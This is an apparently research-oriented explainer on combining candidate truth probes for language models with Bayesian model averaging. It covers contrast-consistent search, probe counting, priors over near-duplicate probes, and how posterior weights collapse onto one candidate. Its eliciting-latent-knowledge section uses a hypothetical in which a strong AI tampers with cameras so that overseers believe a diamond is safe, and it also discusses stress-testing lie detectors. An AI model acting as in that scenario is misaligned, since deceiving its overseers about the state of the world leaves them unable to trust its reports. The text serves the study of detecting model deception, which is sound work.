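# Bayesian model averaging over candidate truth probes, weighted by simplicity or by fit

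## What is being averaged, and why do the candidates conflict?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for making predictions when several models could explain the data and nobody knows which is right. It takes a weighted average of all the models' predictions, weighting each model by the probability that it is the correct one. Here the models are truth probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside a language model as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers have trained many of these probes in recent years, and most do well on simple factual statements. But two probes can pass every available check and still contradict each other on a statement that nobody can check. One may track what the language model represents as true, and the other what a human would believe. Averaging their predictions is one response to this conflict,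 and how well it works depends almost entirely on how the weights are chosen.

### Activations, probes and trusted labels

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, typically thousands of numbers long. These vectors are called activations. The model computes its next token from them, so any information about a statement that it computes and later uses must be encoded in them, though no one can see it by looking at the numbers.

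A probe reads one property off the activations. Nearly all truth probes are linear: they consist of a direction θ, which is a vector as long as the activation, and an offset β. For a statement with activation h the score is

s = θ·h + β

and a high score counts as a verdict of "true". To find θ, a researcher collects statements of known truth value, runs each through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last. What remains is an ordinary fitting problem. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted a logistic regression to 800 true and 800 false statements. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, used something cruder, the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones, because more finely tuned probes transferred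 worse from one answer format to another.

*Social Priors* (2026) derives a truth direction from four sets of 354 statements each: claims about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. On 200 new true and false statements, the direction reached an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.) Detection was less reliable than this ranking might suggest. With a threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1%, the median true-positive rate was 0.50.

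All of this needs trusted labels, which are true/false labels that people are confident are right. People are mostly confident about easy statements, such as where a city is or what a Spanish word means. The labels also reflect the labeller's point of view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label it false, but Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model has no view for the label to match. A probe trained on such labels learns to reproduce them, but it may not learn to read the model's own view.

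### A search without labels

Trusted labels are unavailable where a truth detector would be most useful. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work without them. CCS relies on the fact that if a yes-no question is answered both ways, one answer must be true and the other false. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply learn to tell the two words apart.

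The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1 by passing its linear score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range. Call the results p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. CCS then adjusts θ and the offset to make the sum of two penalties small:

- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first penalty pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes the smaller of them towards zero. Both are needed, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy the first and one that always outputs 0 would satisfy the second. Together they favour a direction that assigns a probability near one to either a statement or its negation and near zero to the other, without using labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking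 the models directly (after correcting for their bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

But neither penalty refers to what the model believes. Any feature that flips between a statement and its negation will satisfy them, including human opinion, since a person who thinks a bridge is safe will deny that it is unsafe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording, and that CCS in effect assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though it may be something else. CCS is also unstable. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open AI research group, describe its effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models, so someone who wants a good probe may have to train many. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner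 and colleagues report a later label-free method that competes with training on human labels in mathematics and on common misconceptions. A practitioner who runs CCS repeatedly and trains a few supervised probes alongside ends up with a varied collection of candidate truth probes. Each behaves like a truth detector on the available checks, but any of them may be tracking something else.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

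Two of the things such a probe might track matter more than the rest, and the standard account of them comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, which takes some camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans by looking at the predicted footage. Most plans that end with a diamond on the screen keep the diamond safe, but a few end that way because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake.

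The predictor must represent the tampering internally to predict what a doctored camera would show. So ARC imagines adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. Christiano and his co-authors describe two very different reporters that this training might produce.

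The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might, for instance, store what object sits at each position in space, while a person thinks in coarser categories like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator looks up the diamond's position, finds the category it falls under, and answers from that. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the footage and the action sequence, reproduces how a person would reason from them, and gives that person's conclusion. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human should believe, whereas the human simulator fills in what the human would believe.

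The direct translator and the human simulator agree on easy questions because a question gets into the training set only if people can tell what happened, so what people would believe is correct. ARC's training set might contain scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and either doesn't tamper or tampers so clumsily that everyone notices. Both reporters then give the same answers and have the same training loss. They disagree when a stronger system tampers in a way that leaves the footage looking normal. When asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

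The same split appears wherever a grader has limits. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the training data leave open whether the system has learned to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's judgement, and these differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the engineer makes systematic errors, a system that copies the engineer fits the labels better than an honest one does. Christiano and colleagues also noticed this, pointing out that simulating a human is in one sense the right way to generate the labels, since they came from a human.

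A linear probe on a language model's activations is about the simplest reporter one could build, and both reporters have counterparts among such probes. The direct translator corresponds to a probe that reads the belief feature, which tracks what the model itself takes to be true. The human simulator corresponds to a probe that reads a human-simulator feature, which tracks what a person would believe about the statement. This second feature would clearly be useful to a model trained to predict human writing. "Belief" is shorthand here, and researchers define it by behaviour. For instance, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when nothing gives it a reason to lie.

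### Rival features in real models

The vault is a thought experiment, but tests by von Klinski and colleagues leave little doubt that present-day probes confuse truth with other properties, though not necessarily with anything as specific as in the vault example. They tested eight probes from earlier work on truth, lying and deception on three datasets they built, in each of which truth runs opposite to a property that normally accompanies it.

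The first property is likelihood. Models trained to be honest usually assign true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a probe that tracks probability will look like a truth probe. To separate the two, the researchers showed the model a series of wrong answers along with a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made a false answer the likelier continuation. The second property is the belief of a character. The researchers prompted the model to play someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so. The third is compliance with instructions. The researchers asked for an answer in square brackets, then presented the correct sum in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Truth was correlated with these properties in the data used to fit the probes, so the fitting procedure could not have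 told them apart.

Jang and colleagues found that a truth probe can also pick up the form the answer has to take. They fitted a probe on activations that followed the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", where it reached an AUC of 0.815. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect" and kept the same proposed answers, the same probe's AUC fell to 0.650. They then identified a small set of directions, typically about eight, that vary with the wording of the instruction. Removing the probe's component along these directions brought the AUC back to 0.802. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the probe mixed the required form of the answer with the model's judgment of whether the proposed answer was correct.

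There is less evidence for a feature that tracks human opinion in particular. The closest result comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who collected statements that are false by modern standards but that people of some past era would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They matched these with statements that the same people would have rejected. A linear probe told the two sets of statements apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, and the truth probe gave both sets low scores. So the model represents what a given group of people would endorse, and represents it separately from truth.

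The −0.003 supports only a limited conclusion, because every statement in that comparison is false, so truth could not influence the second probe, and the people in question are long dead. A probe for what today's labellers believe would have to agree with the truth on almost every easy statement, so its direction would presumably be much closer to the truth probe's. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode linearly as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If that is accurate, the feature that researchers usually call truth is already close to received opinion, and in some models a separate belief feature may be faint or missing. How many truth-like features a typical model has is an open question.

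### The averaging rule

Suppose, then, that someone has several candidate truth probes and a statement on which they give different verdicts, a disputed statement. BMA combines the verdicts like this:

p(true | x, D) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(true | x)

Here x is the disputed statement, k runs over the candidates, pₖ(true | x) is the probability that candidate k assigns to "true", and wₖ is that candidate's weight. D is a set of trusted labels y₁, …, yₙ for other statements x₁, …, xₙ. The weights sum to one, and each is proportional to a prior times a likelihood:

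wₖ = πₖ Lₖ / Σⱼ πⱼ Lⱼ, where Lₖ = p(D | k) = Πᵢ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The prior πₖ is candidate k's weight before anyone looks at the labels. It can be equal for all candidates or favour some, such as those that take fewer bits to specify. The likelihood Lₖ measures fit, and is the product of the probabilities that the probe gave to the labels people assigned. A probe that gave the assigned label a probability of 0.9 for nine statements and 0.1 for a tenth has a likelihood of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Only the ratios between candidates' likelihoods affect the weights. In textbook BMA, each model still has free parameters, and the likelihood averages over all their possible values. A trained probe has a fixed direction, so the plain product is enough, provided that the labels in D weren't used to train it.

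Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) point out in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that Bayesian model averaging assumes exactly one of the candidates generated the data. The weight wₖ is the probability that candidate k did. For probes, the data are labels written by people, so hypothesis k is that the labels follow feature k, with errors about as frequent as the probe's confidence allows for. This is almost literally how the labels were produced if feature k is a human simulator, whereas for the belief feature it holds only to the extent that the labellers and the model are both right. A high weight is therefore evidence that a probe predicts what people write down, which is different from evidence that it reads the model's beliefs.

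The rule also needs probabilities, and a raw probe score is not one. A probe is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives 0.9, nine in ten are true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that passing a score through a sigmoid puts it between 0 and 1 without calibrating it, and that an output of 0.5 may reflect either the model's uncertainty or the probe's failure to read the model. The usual remedy is to fit a scale a and a shift c on labelled statements, so that sigmoid(a·s + c) matches the observed frequencies for raw scores s. The scale affects each probe's weight in the average as well as its output. Each mistake multiplies a probe's likelihood by 0.01 if the probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, but by 0.1 if it gave 0.9. Calibration also depends on which statements are labelled, so a probe calibrated on statements about cities may not be calibrated on disputed ones.

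The sign must also be fixed. If a direction θ satisfies the CCS penalties, so does −θ, which turns every "true" into a "false". For their accuracy figures, Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored higher on the test set, which slightly inflates the results because no probe can then score below 50%. They also suggest a way to choose the sign without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. EleutherAI used labelled examples instead. With either method, an orientation that is right on one kind of statement can be wrong on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published truth probes for two models, of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both "a is larger than b" and "a is smaller than b" statements judge Spanish–English translations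 with an accuracy of 0.97. Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" score 0.07 and 0.55. The 0.07 means that the probe got nearly every answer backwards. Averaging does not protect against such a candidate if its weight came from statements where its sign was right.

### Two probes and one disputed statement

The simplest useful example has two candidates, probe B, which tracks the model's beliefs, and probe H, which tracks human opinion. Both have the correct sign, and each assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own verdict. They might disagree about the statement "the diamond is still in the vault" when the model has registered tampering that a person watching the footage would miss. B then assigns the statement a probability of 0.1, and H assigns it 0.9.

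With equal weights the average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Both candidates are confident, but they disagree. Anyone who saw only the 0.5 couldn't tell this disagreement from ignorance.

If the weight on H is instead 0.9986, the average becomes 0.0014 × 0.1 + 0.9986 × 0.9, or about 0.90, and B has almost no influence on it. Three trusted statements are enough to produce this weight if the priors are equal, the label matches H's verdict and not B's on those three, and B and H give the same verdict on all the others. Each of the three multiplies H's advantage by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds reach 9³ = 729 to 1, which gives H a weight of 729/730, or 0.9986. If the three labels are correct, B has made three errors and the shift is reasonable. If they are misconceptions common among the labellers but absent from the model, B was right all three times, and its loss of weight has moved the average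 from undecided to confidently wrong.

For any weight w_H on H, the average for this statement is 0.1 + 0.8 × w_H, which always lies between the two probes' outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. If both probes assign an easy statement a 0.9 probability of being true, the average is 0.9 whatever the weights are. The weights therefore matter only for statements on which the probes disagree, but the labels used to set them come almost entirely from easy statements.

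## How many candidates are there, and how should copies be counted?

The vault example has two candidates, which is enough to show how the weights work. A real search returns as many probes as are trained, and the prior weight has to be split among all of them. When the trusted labels don't separate the candidates, the likelihoods Lₖ are all about the same, so the posterior weights are about equal to the prior weights. The average then depends on which probes are included and how many copies of each there are.

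### A short list

Collin Burns, lead author of the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that the list of candidates should be short. He offered four hypotheses about a future language model that knows more than people do. First, the model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because few would help it predict text. For a random question, it might be useful to represent whether an answer is true or whether a person would think it is true, but it would hardly be useful to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. Second, researchers could enumerate these features with something like CCS, by finding one and then searching for another that also has a low loss but is decorrelated with the first. Third, one of these features would be the model's belief. Fourth, some unsupervised test would identify which one.

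Burns counted the remaining uncertainty in bits. Singling out one of 2ᵇ equally likely candidates takes b bits, and he usually imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining, or two to eight candidates. Even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, didn't seem very different to him. Under an equal prior, the belief feature starts with a weight of 0.125 among eight candidates and about 0.001 among 1,024. Neither weight is hopelessly small, because if each trusted label on a disputed statement eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten labels would be enough to identify the right one among 1,024, but nobody has such labels.

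The CCS loss does not itself keep the list of candidates short. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a class of arbitrary binary classifiers is optimal under it. For a simple example with linear probes, suppose a model gave each of d facts its own coordinate, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. Any direction whose entries are all large and equal in size would satisfy both CCS penalties, whatever the signs of the entries. There are 2ᵈ such directions, and each sorts the facts differently. With ten facts, choosing among them would already take all ten of Burns's bits. Real networks probably don't store facts one by one, but they may well store groups of claims, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each group with its own direction could double the number of consistent combinations.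 Burns's short list therefore depends on an assumption about what networks learn.

### Twenty directions

Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) was an early test of this bet. Roger used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and he ran every experiment with ten random seeds. He then applied CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones so that no probe could reuse an earlier probe's direction. Roger calls this method recursive CCS, and the idea came from Nora Belrose.

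On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets pooled, the first CCS probe had 92% accuracy and the next, orthogonal to it, had 91%. Accuracy then declined only slightly over 20 rounds, and Roger concluded that for most datasets more than 20 orthogonal probes have similar accuracy. If truth occupied one direction and CCS had found it, the second probe should have done little better than guessing.

However, a good score is less impressive here than it sounds, because Roger also tested untrained probes with random directions, and these averaged 75% on some easy datasets. A little of this comes from scoring each probe in its better orientation, as the CCS paper did. The rest suggests that information about truth is available along a great many directions. This information does come from the language model's training. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted four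 kinds of probe to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the trained model. Burns replied under Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

Another of Roger's experiments seems to contradict the finding of 20 directions. He subtracted the mean activation of the false statements from the mean of the true ones, deleted that single direction from every activation, and trained new probes. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance, whereas deleting the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

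Roger's toy example shows how both results can hold. Every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate separates the two classes perfectly, and the coordinate axes are orthogonal, so recursive CCS could find a perfect probe for every axis. But the difference of the means points along (1, 1, …, 1), and deleting that direction moves both classes to the same point. In a comment on the post, Alex Mennen gave a noisier version in which every coordinate equals one shared quantity plus a small error of its own. Probes along different coordinates are orthogonal, but they give each statement almost the same score because the coordinates vary together.

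Deleting one direction doesn't show how many candidates there are either. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a single direction is in theory enough to erase any two-class linear concept, whether the model's mechanism uses one dimension or eight. Roger's datasets raise another problem, specific to truth probes. They consist of questions with agreed answers, on which a belief probe B and a human-opinion probe H would give nearly the same outputs. Deleting whatever separates the labels there disables both probes, and doesn't show whether they would disagree on a disputed statement.

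### One feature or a million?

Roger concluded that choosing among the candidates takes at least 20 bits, well beyond the 1 to 3 that Burns had in mind. Picking one of 20 directions takes only about 4.3 bits, but he found that combinations of good directions are often good candidates too. Each of the 20 can be either in or out of a combination, so there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, to choose from.

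Burns accepted the experiment but disputed how the directions were counted. He asked how many were functionally equivalent, that is, sorted statements into true and false in roughly the same way. If all 20 were equivalent, he would count them as one. Many different planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space, and he guessed that Roger had found some of these. He took the deletion result as a sign that there was functionally just one truth-like feature.

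Burns's way of counting is the right one for averaging, because an average uses only the probes' outputs. In Mennen's example, the million combinations all give practically the same verdicts, so choosing among them takes no bits. But Roger's figures don't show that his 20 directions are like this, because accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two probes agree. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% on the same statements could differ on as few as 1% of them, if the less accurate probe made all of the other's errors, or on as many as 17%, if they shared no errors.

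One commenter asked whether an ensemble of the 20 probes would beat the best one. Roger doubted it, since a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, which training could have found directly. Another commenter answered that averaging often helps on new data because uncorrelated errors cancel. Both expectations are reasonable, and the gain would depend on how often the probes make the same mistakes, which has not been measured. If they all read a human-simulator feature, averaging them would give a less noisy measure of human opinion rather than truth.

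### Later counts

This exchange dates from 2023 and concerns models that are now old. Researchers have since counted again, often with methods designed to return several directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced CCS's trial-and-error training with a calculation that ranks all the candidate directions at once. They add each statement's activation to that of its negation. Along a direction that flips between the two, the sum cancels and its variance shrinks, and the eigenvalues measure how much. In Llama-2-7B, one direction stood out for Amazon reviews. Two stood out for COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. The stronger tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the weaker picked the correct answer 70% of the time. For other datasets the eigenvalues declined without a clear gap, so it was hard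 to say where the list should end. Burns's enumeration therefore seems feasible, but sentiment can rank first.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, counted the directions that change a model's answers by searching for sets of orthogonal directions where deleting any one, or any positive mixture of them, turns a truthful "yes" into a "no". In Qwen-2.5-7B, a set of five directions still flipped 100% of the answers. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, two directions flipped 100%, but five flipped only 27%. Cho and colleagues found that in 11 models a probe did best when it could use two to eight dimensions, and got worse with more. Interventions on five of those models worked best with one to five dimensions.

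The number of dimensions in a subspace is not a count of candidates like Burns's two to eight, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions. Cho and colleagues stress that they have located a subspace without learning what any direction in it represents. Even a single notion of truth may need more than one direction. Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites.

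Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of candidates in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used a supervised procedure related to Roger's on Llama-3.3-70B, training first on all their kinds of true and false statements together and then on narrower groups. They extracted five orthogonal directions that work across every domain, three shared by four types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), six shared by three of those types, and four more for each single domain. These totals depend partly on when they chose to stop extracting directions.

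Counts also depend on which statements a researcher uses and which token the probe reads. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared the best single direction with a full linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 well-known facts, the AUCs were 0.938 and 0.989, so one direction captured most of the signal. On a mixture of two harder datasets, they were 0.638 and 0.841. Across six models, the average gap fell from 0.094 to 0.016 when the sentences ended at the answer word instead of at a full stop after it. Truth then looks one-dimensional, mainly because the direction picks up the identity of the answer word.

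None of these counts establishes that the list includes a belief feature. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics for Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The weaker model may have no consistent truth direction, and a prior over probes would still assign all of its weight to the candidates. Adding a candidate that always answers 0.5 would at least put some of that weight on a harmless option.

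### What copies do to a prior

Suppose recursive CCS returns 20 near-copies of H and a single B, and the trusted labels fit all of them equally well. If each probe gets equal weight, B's weight is 1/21, or about 0.05. If B again assigns the vault statement a probability of 0.1 and every copy of H assigns it 0.9, the average is 0.86. If each distinct pattern of verdicts gets equal weight instead, B's weight is 1/2, each copy of H gets 1/40, and the average is 0.5. If someone took Roger's combinations literally and entered every mixture of H's 20 directions as a separate candidate, B's weight would be about one in a million.

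In the earlier example, each label that B got wrong and H got right multiplied the odds in H's favour by 9. Twenty copies have the same effect as one or two such labels, and a million copies the same effect as six or seven. But the copies are not evidence about the vault. Their number depends on how many times someone ran the search and how widely the network spreads one feature over its coordinates. Repeated runs are especially likely to produce near-copies. Roger found that CCS runs with different seeds on the same data often have cosine similarities of around 0.4 or higher, whereas two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically be within about 0.03 of zero. The distortion can also favour B, if the belief feature has more copies, and nobody could tell from the average alone which had happened.

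### Grouping probes by their verdicts

The obvious repair is to share the prior among groups of equivalent probes. Start by collecting unlabelled statements and fixing each probe's sign. Run every probe on every statement, and for each pair of probes compute the fraction of statements on which their verdicts differ. Put two probes in the same group if that fraction is below some threshold τ. With G groups, a probe in a group of size n gets the prior

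π = 1 / (G × n)

so each group has a total weight of 1/G however many members it has. All this happens before anyone looks at D, and it needs no labels, so the statements can include the disputed ones that the average is meant to resolve.

Comparing the directions themselves would be quicker, but the ordinary cosine is a poor guide. In Mennen's example it is zero for probes that are nearly interchangeable. Ying and colleagues use a version that takes the spread of the activations into account:

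cos_Σ(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Correlated scores can still mislead when both probes pick up something irrelevant. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on one task, a truth direction accounted for 1% of the variance in the activations and the largest direction orthogonal to it accounted for 33%. If a probe put even a fifth as much weight on that large direction as on truth, more than half of the variance in its scores would come from the large direction. Two such probes could look like copies because both respond to topic, for example. Subtracting each statement's score from that of its negation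 before computing the correlation should remove much of this effect.

B gets 1/21 if τ is so strict that every probe forms its own group, and also if it is so loose that all 21 probes fall into one group and share its weight equally. B gets its 1/2 only from a threshold in between that groups the copies of H together and leaves B out, and there may not be one. If noise makes copies of H differ from one another on 6% of statements, a B that differs from them on 8% is hard to separate. This is likely if most of the unlabelled statements are easy, since B and H agree on those. Counting only disagreements in which both probes are confident may help, because noise mostly flips verdicts that were close to the decision boundary. A probe that reads partly B and partly H can also be within τ of both, and a rule that merges groups whenever they share a member will then join B to H.

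Whether two probes count as copies also depends on the statements used to compare them. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transfer well to one another. But when the model changes its answer to please the user, these single-domain probes do little better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.55, while the probe trained on every domain still works. A comparison that left those cases out might well count all of these probes as copies and split one share of the prior among them, even though only the probe trained on every domain can detect this kind of lie.

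## Why does the average collapse onto one candidate?

The trusted labels can outweigh even a carefully divided prior, and they usually do so in favour of a single candidate. Once one probe has almost all of the posterior weight, the average is effectively that probe's output. This is usually called collapse. It follows directly from the formula for the weights, and it can happen even when no candidate is better than the others.

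### How the odds grow

Take two candidates, Q and R. Dividing Q's weight by R's cancels the denominator they share, and taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

log(w_Q / w_R) = log(π_Q / π_R) + Σᵢ log[p_Q(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p_R(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The left-hand side is the posterior log-odds, and the first term on the right is the prior log-odds. Each label adds one log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if Q gave that label the higher probability, negative if R did, and zero if the probabilities are equal. These ratios sum to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that Q and R assign to the whole set of labels. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

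If the terms average δ nats in Q's favour, n labels contribute about nδ, and the odds are roughly

w_Q / w_R ≈ (π_Q / π_R) × exp(nδ)

The prior affects the odds only once, while the effect of the labels grows exponentially with their number. Suppose both probes give their own verdicts a probability of 0.8, and Q is wrong on 19% of statements and R on 20%. Over 1,000 labels, Q gets ten more right than R. Each of those ten adds log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the log odds, so with equal priors the odds in favor of Q are 4¹⁰, a little over a million to one. That is enough to cancel the disadvantage B had when every mixture of H's directions counted as a separate candidate. If the gap persists for another 1,000 labels, the odds reach a trillion to one.

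Monteith, Carroll and colleagues give an example with even less data in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. On 100 labels, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%, although it has only one more correct answer. At the same accuracies on 1,000 labels, the factor would exceed two trillion.

The advantage can come from calibration rather than accuracy. Suppose Q and R are both right 80% of the time, but R assigns its verdicts a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8. R then loses about 0.43 nats per label on average relative to Q, and after 1,000 labels the odds against it are about 10¹⁸⁶ to one. R would need an accuracy above 89% to match Q, so an uncalibrated probe can easily lose to a less accurate one.

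In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos (1997) used BMA to combine rules learned from data. He reports that the weights were highly unequal even when the models' accuracies differed little, and that often only one model influenced the result. In one experiment, he averaged over every possible rule of a certain kind for trading foreign currency. The average usually gave the same answer as the single best rule, although the data were noisy and the samples fairly small.

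### Soft model selection

Domingos also asked whether posterior weights improve predictions. His main comparison was with bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the same data and gives each an equal vote. One possible explanation for bagging's success was that it approximates BMA. *Why Does Bagging Work?* tested this on 26 datasets by replacing the equal votes of bagged decision trees with posterior weights. If the explanation were right, the posterior weights should have done at least as well as equal votes, but they did worse on a large majority of the datasets. *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) found that BMA also made more errors than simpler ways of combining sets of rules. Domingos blamed overfitting, in which a method fits accidents of the training data.

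Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that these results were to be expected, and described BMA as "soft model selection". BMA assumes that a single hypothesis is true, and spreads the weight over several only because a limited sample doesn't yet show which one. More data make the hypotheses easier to tell apart, so the weight has to concentrate. Minka sees the only flaw as the belief that BMA is a way of combining models.

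The difference shows in the order of the sum and the product. BMA gives the labels the probability

Σₖ πₖ Πᵢ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which multiplies over labels first, so that a single candidate has to account for all of them. A model that really combined the candidates, with mixing weights vₖ, would give

Πᵢ Σₖ vₖ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and different candidates could then account for different labels. Suppose there are two labels, to which Q assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and R assigns 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the first expression gives 0.09 and the second gives 0.25. The second is higher because it allows for Q being reliable on one sort of statement and R on the other, a possibility that BMA leaves out. (Stacking chooses its weights by maximising an expression of the second kind.)

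Minka's example uses three overlapping circles on a plane. The correct label for a point is "o" if the point lies inside at least two of the circles, and "x" otherwise. Each circle also serves as a hypothesis that labels the points inside it "o" and all others "x". A hypothesis is wrong about the points that lie inside its circle alone, and about the points that lie inside both of the other circles but outside its own. At most one of the three hypotheses is wrong at any point, so a vote that weights them equally labels every point correctly.

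BMA moves away from this perfect answer as it gets more data. The circles are not quite symmetrical, and the top one fits the labels slightly better than the other two. With few labels, the three weights are similar and the vote is nearly right. As labels accumulate, BMA shifts all the weight to the top circle, and accuracy on a fixed set of test points falls. Minka adds that this happens whenever the error rates differ, however slightly. With rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA will eventually put all the weight on the second hypothesis.

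Held-out labels remove one of Domingos's worries, because a probe gets no credit for labels it has memorised. They don't affect Minka's argument, which doesn't depend on overfitting.

Monteith and colleagues later tested the argument on 50 datasets, using the same ten decision trees and changing only the weights. Average accuracy was 82.8% with equal votes and 81.6% with BMA weights, compared with 82.4% for a single tree trained on all the data. But two datasets account for about 70% of the gap between BMA and equal votes. On the other 48, the gap averages about a third of a percentage point, so collapse often reduces accuracy only slightly. For truth probes, collapse is likely to do more harm on disputed statements, where it replaces a cautious 0.5 with one probe's confident score.

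### Collapse without a better candidate

In the circles example, one hypothesis fits better than the others. Now suppose Q and R both have error rates of about 20% and disagree on 200 of 1,000 labelled statements. On the 800 where they agree, both are right 700 times and wrong 100 times. On the 200 where they disagree, each is right about half the time. Each assigns a probability of 0.8 to its own verdicts, which matches its overall accuracy.

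Only the disagreements affect the weights. Each one moves the log-odds by 1.39 nats, up if the label matches Q's verdict and down if it matches R's. Since neither probe is better on these statements, this is like tossing a fair coin 200 times and tracking how far heads is ahead. The expected total is zero, but the standard deviation is √200 × 1.39, or about 19.6 nats. A shift of that size changes the odds between the probes by a factor of e^19.6, which is more than 300 million.

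| Split of the 200 disagreements | Accuracy of the two probes | Odds for the leader | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 99 | 80.1% and 79.9% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 105 to 95 | 80.5% and 79.5% | 1 million to 1 | 52% |
| 110 to 90 | 81% and 79% | 1 trillion to 1 | 18% |
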